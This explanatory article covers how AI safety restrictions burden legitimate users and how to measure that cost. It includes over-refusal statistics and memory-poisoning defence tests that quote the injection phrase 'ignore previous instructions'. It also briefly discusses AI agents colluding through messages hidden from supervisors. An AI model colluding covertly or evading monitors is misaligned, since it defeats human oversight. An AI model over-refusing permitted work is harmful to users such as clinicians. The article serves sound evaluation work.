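# What safety measures that restrict information cost harmless AI users, and how to measure it

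## What do these measures restrict, and why do harmless users pay for them?

An information restriction is a safety measure that limits what an AI system can learn, access or pass on. For example, a developer might delete virology papers from a model's training text, cut an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) off from the internet, or use a second model to intercept questions about poisons. Most of those affected are benign users, meaning people or programs with a legitimate purpose. They include virologists, nurses and security engineers, whose ordinary work can look alarming out of context. The collateral cost of a restriction is whatever benign users lose because of it.

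Developers have two main worries. The familiar one is misuse, where somebody gets a capable model to help with a weapon or a break-in to a computer network. The newer one is collusion among AI agents, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent might negotiate every week with a supplier's sales agent. If the two settle into a pattern that keeps prices high, the hospital loses, though nobody told either agent to cheat. The pattern can last because, as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes, collusion is under some conditions an equilibrium of a repeated game, so neither side gains by breaking it off alone. Agents might also coordinate through messages hidden in text that looks innocent to a human supervisor. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani,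 Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) discusses restricting agents' tools, filtering their training data and paraphrasing their messages as defences, and warns that filtering and paraphrasing can make the agents worse at their tasks.

### Six places where a request can lose information

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI agent about botulinum toxin, which doctors inject in tiny doses to relax muscles and governments treat as a potential weapon. A patient who received it for muscle spasms now has trouble swallowing. The pharmacist wants to know how long the effect will last, whether antitoxin would still help, and whether any of the patient's other medicines could be making the muscle weakness worse.

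The pharmacist can lose useful information before typing anything, because a developer who fears that a model will help with biological weapons can remove relevant material from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of AI risks and safeguards, rates such filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and apparently more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering out a broad field could also remove knowledge the pharmacist needs, because clinical toxicology and weapons work draw on the same field. Some developers of biological models, which train on DNA sequences instead of text, have voluntarily left out virology data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access.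 Developers can also try to suppress knowledge a model already has through further training, known as unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this can make a model substantially safer but sacrifices some good uses of the same knowledge.

Context is the text a model can use while it works, including the question, earlier messages, documents and notes from other agents. Developers limit it to keep confidential records from leaking and to reduce the shared information agents could use to coordinate. If a pharmacist asks whether one of a patient's medicines is causing a problem, an agent that can't see the patient's medication list can only name medicines that could cause it. The pharmacist then has to check those against the list by hand.

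Sandboxing confines an agent to an environment with restricted tools and network access, where it can do little damage. For instance, it may stop the agent from posting online or editing files. This guards against malicious users who want the agent to attack something, the agent's own mistakes, and unsupervised contact with other agents. But it can also prevent the agent from doing jobs that consist of acting on the outside world. The pharmacist's needs are more modest, but an agent limited to a short list of approved websites might still reach the hospital's drug catalogue and miss last week's safety notice from the manufacturer.

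Even a permitted tool may return a degraded result. A developer can round numbers, drop fields or add noise (small random changes) to stop an agent from piecing together private records from many queries or using exact values to coordinate with another agent. In this case, an error of a few days in the injection date could matter a lot, since antitoxin works best when given early.

Developers can also alter the output text with a paraphraser, a model that rewrites another model's text in different words. They propose this mainly to disrupt messages that one agent might hide for another. The pharmacist loses nothing if the meaning is preserved, but a paraphrase can remove a detail that matters. A unit of one brand of botulinum toxin does not equal a unit of another, so replacing the brand name with "botulinum toxin" makes a correct statement about dose dangerous.

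The last restriction is on whether the system answers at all. A classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can block the question. The system can also use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a policy under which more clinical questions go to the company's Fable 5 model, while toxicology questions still fall back to the weaker Opus 5. The pharmacist's question is on the border between these two categories.

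### Why the cost falls on people who mean no harm

Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same facts serve helpful and harmful ends. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, an example Anthropic gives in defence of its caution. Computer security knowledge is also dual-use, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes cybersecurity as one of the clearest places where better models both strengthen defences and bring new risks. Even a filter that identifies dual-use subjects correctly will block some good uses, because it works mostly from text and can't reliably tell harmless users from harmful ones.

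Restrictions also apply to every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million questions about toxins in a month, 100 of them from people who want to hurt somebody. Its filter stops 85 of those 100 and has a false positive rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions. Since 2% of 999,900 is about 20,000, the filter blocks about 235 harmless questions for every harmful one, and almost everyone it blocks is a harmless user. Frustrating 20,000 pharmacists and students may still be justified if one success among the 100 could kill thousands of people.

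Developers often impose limits before they know that a danger is real, which adds to the burden on harmless users. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card (the safety documentation) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability. It activated the safeguards for that level anyway because it could not rule this out. That is a reasonable way to handle a severe risk, but if the model turns out to be less capable than feared, its legitimate users will have been restricted unnecessarily.

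Errors also add up across safeguards. Since no single safeguard is reliable, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that developers may need several at once. If each of the six points on the pharmacist's route wrongly restricted 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, about 11% would be restricted at least once (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a question about botulinum toxin will tend to trigger several safeguards, while one about holiday plans will tend to trigger none. This overlap lowers the total number of people affected but concentrates the harm on those who work in sensitive fields.

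Safeguards can also be unfair to harmless users, because determined attackers are more likely to keep trying to get past them. Rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps sometimes works, but a pharmacist with a patient waiting may give up instead.

### Four kinds of collateral cost

A refused answer is the easiest loss to see. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory method that removes human cells from patient samples so that microbial DNA is easier to detect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the other models answered. One anecdote cannot give a refusal rate, but LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusals on between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks, depending on the model and the software around it.

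A worse answer is harder to measure, because it has to be compared with the answer the user would otherwise have received. The fallback model may reply fluently but miss a drug interaction that the stronger model would have caught. In the comparison by bede.im, the molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the older Opus 5's reply 75%. Opus 5.5 refused to answer, so nobody knows what it would have scored or how much a user lost by relying on the older model.

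Restrictions also take time, money and effort, even when the user eventually gets the full answer. Content filters need extra computation, which somebody has to pay for, and a paraphraser adds a delay. The refusal that bede.im recorded cost a few cents, about half as much as a complete answer from one of the competing models. For most professionals, the time spent rewording the question, trying another system or phoning a colleague is a bigger loss than the money.

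Finally, users may lose an ability without knowing it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted help with developing the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Users saw a notice when a restriction affected their requests about biology or cybersecurity, but not when it affected requests about frontier AI development. The model still replied, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective (Fortune, 2026), so a user could mistake a weakened answer for the model's best. The company estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, but that figure doesn't measure how much worse the answers became or what people did with them. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible and conceded that "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced from *Wired*. Willison, a software blogger, welcomed the change but wanted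 the company to drop the whole category of refusals.

This kind of loss can occur without secrecy. If a developer removed toxicology from a model's training data, the model may give the pharmacist a thin answer without withholding anything, and no log would show a blocked request. Someone would have to build or find a comparable model without the restriction to discover that anything was missing.

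### The trade-off curve

A developer can usually make a restriction stricter or looser, and wants to know what each change achieves. Suppose the imaginary toxin filter has three settings and still receives a million questions a month. The last column shows benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes when nobody is attacking it. Without the filter, the agent is assumed to complete all of them.

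| Setting | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | about 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Middle | 85 | about 20,000 | 98% |
| Strict | 95 | about 100,000 | 90% |

Plotting the protection gained against the benign utility lost and joining the three points gives a trade-off curve. Its slope shows how many more harmless requests are blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Moving from lenient to middle stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 15,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each harmful one stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only ten more and blocks another 80,000, or 8,000 for each. Whether the last step is worth taking depends on what those ten requests could lead to, which the curve doesn't show.

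Moving along the curve always means giving up some protection or blocking more harmless requests. A Pareto improvement increases protection without blocking more harmless requests, or blocks fewer of them without reducing protection. Suppose engineers retrain the filter on better examples of clinical questions, and at the middle setting it still stops 85 harmful requests but now blocks 8,000 harmless ones instead of 20,000. Benign users are better off and nobody is less safe. Turning the old filter down from middle to lenient would have blocked only 5,000 harmless requests, but it would have let 25 more harmful ones through. A company could announce that it had cut false positives in either case, so readers need the number of harmful requests stopped before and after the change to tell which happened.

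## How is the cost to harmless users measured?

The table for the imaginary toxin filter was based on the assumption that the unfiltered system completes every legitimate task, so each blocked request counted as one lost task. Real systems fail at many tasks even without restrictions, and they may fail at different ones from run to run. An evaluator therefore has to separate the failures a restriction causes from those that would have happened anyway.

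### The paired experiment

The basic method is to run the same harmless tasks with and without the restriction and compare the results task by task. For the pharmacist's agent, it could go like this:

1. Collect legitimate tasks that resemble real work, such as 200 questions about patients' medicines, and write down what counts as a correct answer to each.
2. Run the agent on all 200 without the restriction. This run is the baseline.
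3. Switch the restriction on and run the agent again, with the same model, instructions, tools, documents and grader.
4. Repeat both runs several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.
5. For each task, compare the two results. Count the tasks that the agent lost and the tasks that it gained.

Suppose the agent answers 150 questions correctly at baseline and 142 with the restriction. If the evaluator treats the two runs as separate samples, the drop of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of almost 9 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. But both runs use the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. If only 16 answers changed, 12 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the margin of error shrinks to just under 4 points. Pairing the results this way removes the variation that comes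 from some questions being harder than others.

### Three formulas

The change in benign utility comes straight from those counts:

change in benign utility = (tasks gained − tasks lost) ÷ number of tasks

In the example, the change is (4 − 12) ÷ 200, or −4 percentage points. If the tasks come in groups, such as several questions about each patient, the evaluator can calculate the change for each group and then average those changes. Otherwise a patient with 60 questions would outweigh one with five.

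The false positive rate counts wrong interventions, whether or not they change the final answer:

false positive rate = harmless items blocked or removed ÷ harmless items checked

An item can be a request, a document, a message or a stored memory. The evaluator has to know which items are harmless. This is easy in a laboratory where nobody has planted anything harmful, and much harder in live traffic.

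Token overhead measures the extra computation. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and companies usually charge for language models by the token.

token overhead = tokens the safeguard uses ÷ tokens the unrestricted system uses

A safeguard that searches for fixed phrases uses no tokens, while one that runs every message through a second model can use many. This formula leaves out any extra tokens the agent uses because of the restriction, for example when a sandbox blocks one website and the agent tries three others. To include those, the evaluator can compare the total tokens used in the two runs.

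### A worked case: four memory defences

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) used a paired design to test defences against memory poisoning, an attack in which someone plants false text in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later treats it as fact. The defences withhold text that looks suspicious, so when they flag harmless text by mistake, the agent loses information it should remember.

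Bhowmik took five conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations with questions about their content, and cut each to its first 150 messages. Bhowmik then removed most of the original questions because they depended on later messages and no agent could have answered them. Of the 255 questions left, 200 had an answer in the conversation, and the right response to the other 55 was to decline to answer.

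The agent read each conversation message by message, stored what seemed worth remembering, and retrieved the ten most similar memories for each question. Bhowmik ran it with no defence, with each of four defences alone, and with all four together, three times per conversation. Sanitisation searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Provenance checking blocked messages that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection used a language model to check whether each message looked suspicious before the agent stored anything from it. The reranker used the same model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory, but the model did not receive the question or the message behind the memory. Nobody attacked the agent, so everything a defence removed was a false positive.

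| Defence | Harmless items removed | Token overhead | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | none | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance checking | none | 0% | +0.8 |
| Anomaly detection | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Reranker | 2.2% of memories judged | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories judged | 4.5% | +4.7 |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, with margins of error between 2.4 and 4.6 points. The gains aren't good evidence of a benefit either. LoCoMo does not record where messages come from, so provenance checking could never block anything and served as a placebo. Even so, accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with it, because the agent happened to store different memories. Anomaly detection blocked the same three messages in every set of runs, which changed what the agent stored afterwards, so Bhowmik does not count anomaly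 detection's 4.7-point gain as an improvement.

The reranker did more damage than its accuracy suggests. It dropped 169 of the 7,650 memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An outside annotator who did not know how the answers had turned out examined 50 of the drops, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. The content of the memory gave any reason for the drop in only two of the 50 cases. Of the other 48 drops, 22 removed an irrelevant memory and 26 removed a relevant one. In only three of those 26 cases had the baseline agent answered correctly and the agent with the reranker incorrectly. The agent often managed without the missing memory, but the same mistakes might have caused more wrong answers on a harder set of questions.

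An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, the agent with the reranker used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, while the baseline agent used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o mini without any defence and found that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

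Fallbacks can cause the same confusion in tests of commercial systems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who did not search the logs would have graded some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

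### Why "no difference found" does not mean "no cost"

Bhowmik reports no detectable cost, which is a weaker claim than no cost. The 95% confidence interval for the reranker's effect, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.8. A true loss of 2 points would fit the data, and on a service that handles a million legitimate tasks a month, it would mean 20,000 more failures each month.

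The same problem comes up with live systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that guard a model against attempts to get round its safety training, and reports no statistically significant increase in refusals on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a later version, puts the earlier system's refusal rate on live traffic at 0.38%, or 3,800 per million requests, and its extra computation at 23%. It concludes that the refusals and added computation limited the earlier system's practical use.

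In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the restriction makes no difference unless the results contradict this. Ten tasks rarely provide enough evidence to do so, so a study that small is likely to find "no difference" even when the restriction does real harm. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the difference is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, unless the results rule this out. A study with ten tasks would almost certainly fail this test because it would have too little data to rule out such a difference.

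Because a developer is worried about losses, not gains, it can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. The simplest way to run one is to check whether the bad end of the confidence interval is within the margin. Bhowmik ran no such test, but the bad end of the published interval was a loss of 2.6 points. The reranker would therefore have passed with a margin of 3 points, but would have failed with a margin of 2, even though nobody had shown that it did any harm. A pass would still be fragile, because the interval mainly reflects which questions Bhowmik happened to use, and five conversations are a small sample of what people discuss with agents.

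### How much usable information a restriction removes

A loss of 6 points can be minor or total, depending on how much the restricted information helped. It is minor if the document had raised an agent's success rate by 60 points, but if the document had raised it by only 6, the restriction removes the document's entire benefit.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a way to measure what a piece of information is worth. Steganography is the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. They reason that a hidden message should help an agent that can decode it more than an equally capable agent that can't. To compare the two, they define generalised V-information, which is the gain in task success from seeing a message:

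I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

X is what the agent already has, Z is the message, and Y is the correct answer. U is the best average score that any agent in a chosen group, V, can achieve with the information given. The score can be accuracy or anything else the evaluator cares about. The choice of group matters because the same message can help one agent and not another. For example, a report in French has no value by this measure to agents that read only English, no matter how many facts it contains.

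Anwar and colleagues use the measure to detect hidden messages, but it can be adapted to calculate how much a safeguard reduces an agent's performance. An evaluator would give an agent the same tasks without a document, with the full document, and with the version the safeguard allows. If the success rates are 50%, 80% and 74%, the full document raises the success rate by 30 percentage points and the restricted version raises it by 24.

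share of usable information lost = 1 − (74 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.2

The restriction removed a fifth of the document's usable information. Benign utility, a different measure, fell by 6 points.

U refers to the best agent in the group, but an experiment covers only the agents that somebody tried, and better instructions might get more out of the restricted document. The fraction becomes unstable when the document is worth little. If the document raises success by only 2 points, a random error of 1 point in the restricted score changes the fraction by 0.5. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. For example, a paraphraser that removes brand names might leave the answers to most questions about botulinum toxin unaffected but ruin the answers to every question about dose.

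### Test sets for over-refusal

Evaluators often test safeguards that refuse or block requests with existing sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest and OR-Bench are two well-known early examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores replies in a typical way, using a second model to label each one as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

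XSTest is now too easy for current models to show much difference between them. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 6.2% to 32.8% in OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, and 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer collection. The harder collections concentrate on prompts that are likely to provoke a refusal, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users meet one. They are more useful for comparing models, or two versions of the same safeguard.

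Results also depend on which parts of the system the evaluator counts. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, the lowest share among the six models, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. If both count, Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% and ranks fourth. In its own assessment, Anthropic puts Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. That is consistent with the refusals the model writes itself, but users also get no answer when the classifier blocks a prompt.

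Even recognising a refusal is difficult. When Jordan searched replies for typical refusal phrases, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of all prompts, but two judge models that read the whole replies classified only 20.9% as refusals. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The phrase search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, finding 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because they sounded more conversational. Jordan also took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and repeated them four times. For five of the six models, roughly a tenth of these prompts received both answers and refusals, so a single run can easily misclassify a borderline prompt.

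Another weakness of testing only harmless prompts is that a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) addresses this with 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the framing of the task the same and varies the biological risk between benign, borderline and dual-use. A model that refuses all three is probably reacting to the subject rather than the danger. The collection also includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse, which show whether a low refusal rate comes from good judgement or from having no limits.

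### Evidence from real use

Test sets contain only the questions that somebody thought to include. To find out what happens to actual users, a developer can take a random sample of blocked requests and ask experts to decide which were harmless. Bhowmik did this on a small scale with the 50 dropped memories. This method gives the share of blocks that were mistakes, which can differ greatly from the false positive rate. For the imaginary toxin filter, a false positive rate of 2% meant that nearly every block was a mistake.

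A model can review refusals faster than experts can, but it will miss many of a safeguard's mistakes if it shares the safeguard's assumptions. *WildReward* (2026) describes a model that sorts refusals in real chat logs into justified and false ones. Its instructions treat a refusal as correct if the user's question was "harmful / sensitive", and they include self-harm among the examples. The model could therefore mark a refusal as justified when a nurse had asked how to assess a patient's risk of self-harm.

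In a randomised rollout, the developer doesn't have to judge each request. It switches the restriction on for a random half of users and compares the two groups' results, such as how many finish their work. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, explains that this is difficult for refusals because the developer has to deliberately answer some risky prompts it would normally refuse, and because companies that build products on another company's model can't control when that model refuses. Answering those prompts is less of an ethical problem if the developer already considers both settings safe enough and only wants to know which one users find acceptable.

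Kireyev used the randomness of the models as a partial substitute. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, so Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts in public chat logs from 15 models and checked whether the user sent another message. Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, so simply comparing refused users with the rest would overstate the effect of refusals. For the model Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts.

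Users may continue a conversation without having gotten what they needed. In one set of GPT-3.5 logs, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Treating continued conversation as success would therefore count a pharmacist who has to reword a question four times as a success. The study also covers mostly older models and only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, so its percentages may not apply to routine clinical questions put to a current model.

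Other researchers have used votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same website to estimate how moderation policies affect models' market shares. These studies leave little doubt that users dislike refusals, but a user's dislike of a reply is a poor measure of how much they lost.

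Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to sensitive requests. Replies that seemed cooperative but were too vague to act on cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People who received these replies still lacked the details they had asked for, and weren't told that anything was missing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied even with invented answers than with refusals. For a pharmacist deciding whether antitoxin would still help, an invented answer could be far worse than none. A developer that measured only satisfaction would have a reason to prefer restrictions that users don't notice.

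### Requests, sessions or users

The same number of wrong blocks can look negligible or serious depending on the denominator. Suppose 100,000 people each send a service 100 requests a month, all of them harmless, and a filter blocks 20,000 of the 10 million requests, or 0.2%. If each block falls on a different person, one in five users is blocked once. If the blocks fall evenly on 2,000 toxicologists, only 2% of users are affected, but each toxicologist loses ten of their 100 requests.

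In real data, for example, Bhowmik's reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and the agent retrieved ten memories per question. If the drops had been independent, about 20% of questions would have lost at least one memory. The actual figure was 14.9%, because some questions lost several. The per-memory and per-question rates can't be calculated from each other without knowing how the errors cluster.

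Published figures for Fable 5 variously measure the share of sessions, traffic or organisations affected. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. If a typical session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean one in only about 0.26% of requests. Anthropic expected the restriction on frontier AI development to affect 0.03% of traffic, and it affected 0.1% of organisations according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation. The commentary also argues that such counts may miss the worst harm from a hidden restriction. If half of all organisations begin to suspect that a strange answer is deliberate sabotage, they lose confidence in the model even if it never restricts them.

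A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. That could be a drop from 40% of biology questions to 6%, or from 1% to 0.15%.

Averaging over many kinds of questions can hide a large loss in one of them. In Jordan's tests, the classifier blocked about 9% of all harmless prompts meant for Opus 5, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts in a collection called OKTest and 17.4% of those in OR-Bench-Hard.

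## What does removing dangerous material from training data cost?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. A developer who doesn't want a model to know about nerve agents can delete the relevant documents from that collection. Deleting documents leaves no blocked requests to count, so the paired experiment requires a second model, trained from scratch on the unfiltered text, as its baseline. Training that second model is expensive, so most published evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

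Researchers divide what a model could learn into the forget domain, which is the subject the developer wants the model to be bad at, and the retain domain, which is everything it should still do well. They count worse performance in the retain domain as a cost, but worse performance in the forget domain as a success, even when it affects harmless users.

### Deleting documents and deleting words

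Document filtering usually goes like this:

1. Collect examples of text from the forget domain and from outside it, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
2. Run the classifier over the training collection. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the document looks more like the forget domain.
3. Choose a threshold and delete every document that scores above it.
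4. Fill the gap with other text, or repeat some of what is left, so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount.
5. Train both models and compare them on tests of each domain.

Lowering the threshold deletes more of the forget domain but also more harmless text. A developer can plot this trade-off as a curve by training one model at each of several thresholds. Each point on the curve requires a complete training run, whereas an engineer could change the setting of the imaginary toxin filter in an afternoon.

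In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train models with little knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. They first used a word search, which takes little compute, to flag every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The list included "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which are part of everyday medical research. The search flagged 8.42% of about 410 million documents. In some versions, a classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the collection.

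O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a much stricter threshold, deleting a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105. They accepted many false positives to miss as little dangerous text as possible. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Deleting a whole document discards harmless text when only a few sentences are about the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. Their classifier scores each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. With masking, the model still receives the tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a blank marker, so the model never receives the original token.

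Rathi and Radford's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Models this small have no weapons skills worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain. Biology was the nearby subject they most wanted to protect. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents would have needlessly discarded the other half. Document filtering also leaves a lot of medical text behind, because about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

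To draw the trade-off curves, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. At any given loss on medical text, the models with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those with document filtering, so token filtering was a Pareto improvement. It still did some harm, though, and the most aggressive settings made the models worse at everything.

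Rathi and Radford converted the difference in loss into computation, which is easier to picture. They estimated how much an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. For the largest model with token removal, it would need about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Each filter ran at its own best threshold, so these figures show how strongly the filters suppressed medical ability, while the curves show how much harmless ability was lost in the process.

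### Losses outside the forget domain

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and report that filtering did not degrade unrelated abilities. They divided training into a long main stage and a short final stage, which contained more scientific and instructional text. In each stage they either deleted everything the word search flagged or used the classifier to keep some of it. The table shows the change from the unfiltered model in percentage points. MMLU is a broad exam in academic subjects, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the general average also includes two tests of common sense.

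| Main stage | Final stage | Weapons-related biology | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search only | Word search only | −9.8 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Word search only | With classifier | −9.3 | −0.1 | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| With classifier | With classifier | −9.2 | −1.0 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| With classifier | Word search only | −8.7 | −1.8 | +1.8 | +0.2 |

The unfiltered model scored 39.7% on weapons-related biology, where guessing would give 25%. The first filter removed about two-thirds of that margin above guessing. The model trained with it lost only half a point on the general average, and the models trained with the other three filters scored higher than the unfiltered model.

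Those gains come mostly from LAMBADA, a test whose scores can change for reasons unrelated to filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model further on multiple-choice questions, its LAMBADA score rose by 9.7 points. Without LAMBADA, the first filter's average loss is 0.8 points and the second filter's gain shrinks to 0.1. MMLU is more informative here because it tests academic knowledge. Both models whose final-stage data excluded everything the word search flagged scored about 1.7 points lower on MMLU. Four training runs are too few to establish a pattern, but filtering the final stage would be likely to reduce academic knowledge, since that stage contains many scientific papers.

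The losses were surprisingly small given how much harmless text the filters deleted. In a test collection that included ordinary web pages, the word search found 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share was probably higher in the real training text, where few pages are about dangerous pathogens. If the classifier was roughly right at its 0.5 threshold, almost nine in ten of the documents that the word search flagged in the main stage were harmless.

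Even the filter that used the classifier in the final stage made strange mistakes. A random sample of its deletions included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to protect software from reverse engineering. Losing these does little harm, because a model can learn about oil and basketball from thousands of other pages. The same sample contained an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics and a paper on whether infections cause Crohn's disease. The filter is more likely to have removed other pages on those subjects too, and a general exam has few questions that would reveal the gap in the model's knowledge.

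At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for losses closer to the forbidden subject. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter at several thresholds. They then compared how far each pair rose above guessing:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (accuracy without filter − accuracy from guessing)

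At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a reduction of a third. There was no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science (ordinary chemistry and biology). When the filtering was too aggressive, the main loss was in natural science.

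Again, finding no significant drop doesn't show that filtering did no harm. The models also had little specialist knowledge to lose, since even the unfiltered one scored less than 9 points above guessing on the dangerous questions. Testing models that know so little about a subject can't show how much an expert would lose. The same filtering threshold could have quite different effects on a commercial model that answers most such questions correctly.

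Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test scores poorly predict the trade-off. The classifier that scored best on a set of artificial documents was a large model with written instructions. When they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore has to train models to measure a filter's trade-off.

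Rathi and Radford found similar losses in subjects close to the material they filtered. Their filtered models did little better than guessing on medical exam questions. They report no noticeable damage to the knowledge they meant to keep, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, while scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed the same. A cell biologist is therefore more likely than a historian to notice a medical filter, and an average over all subjects would hide the difference.

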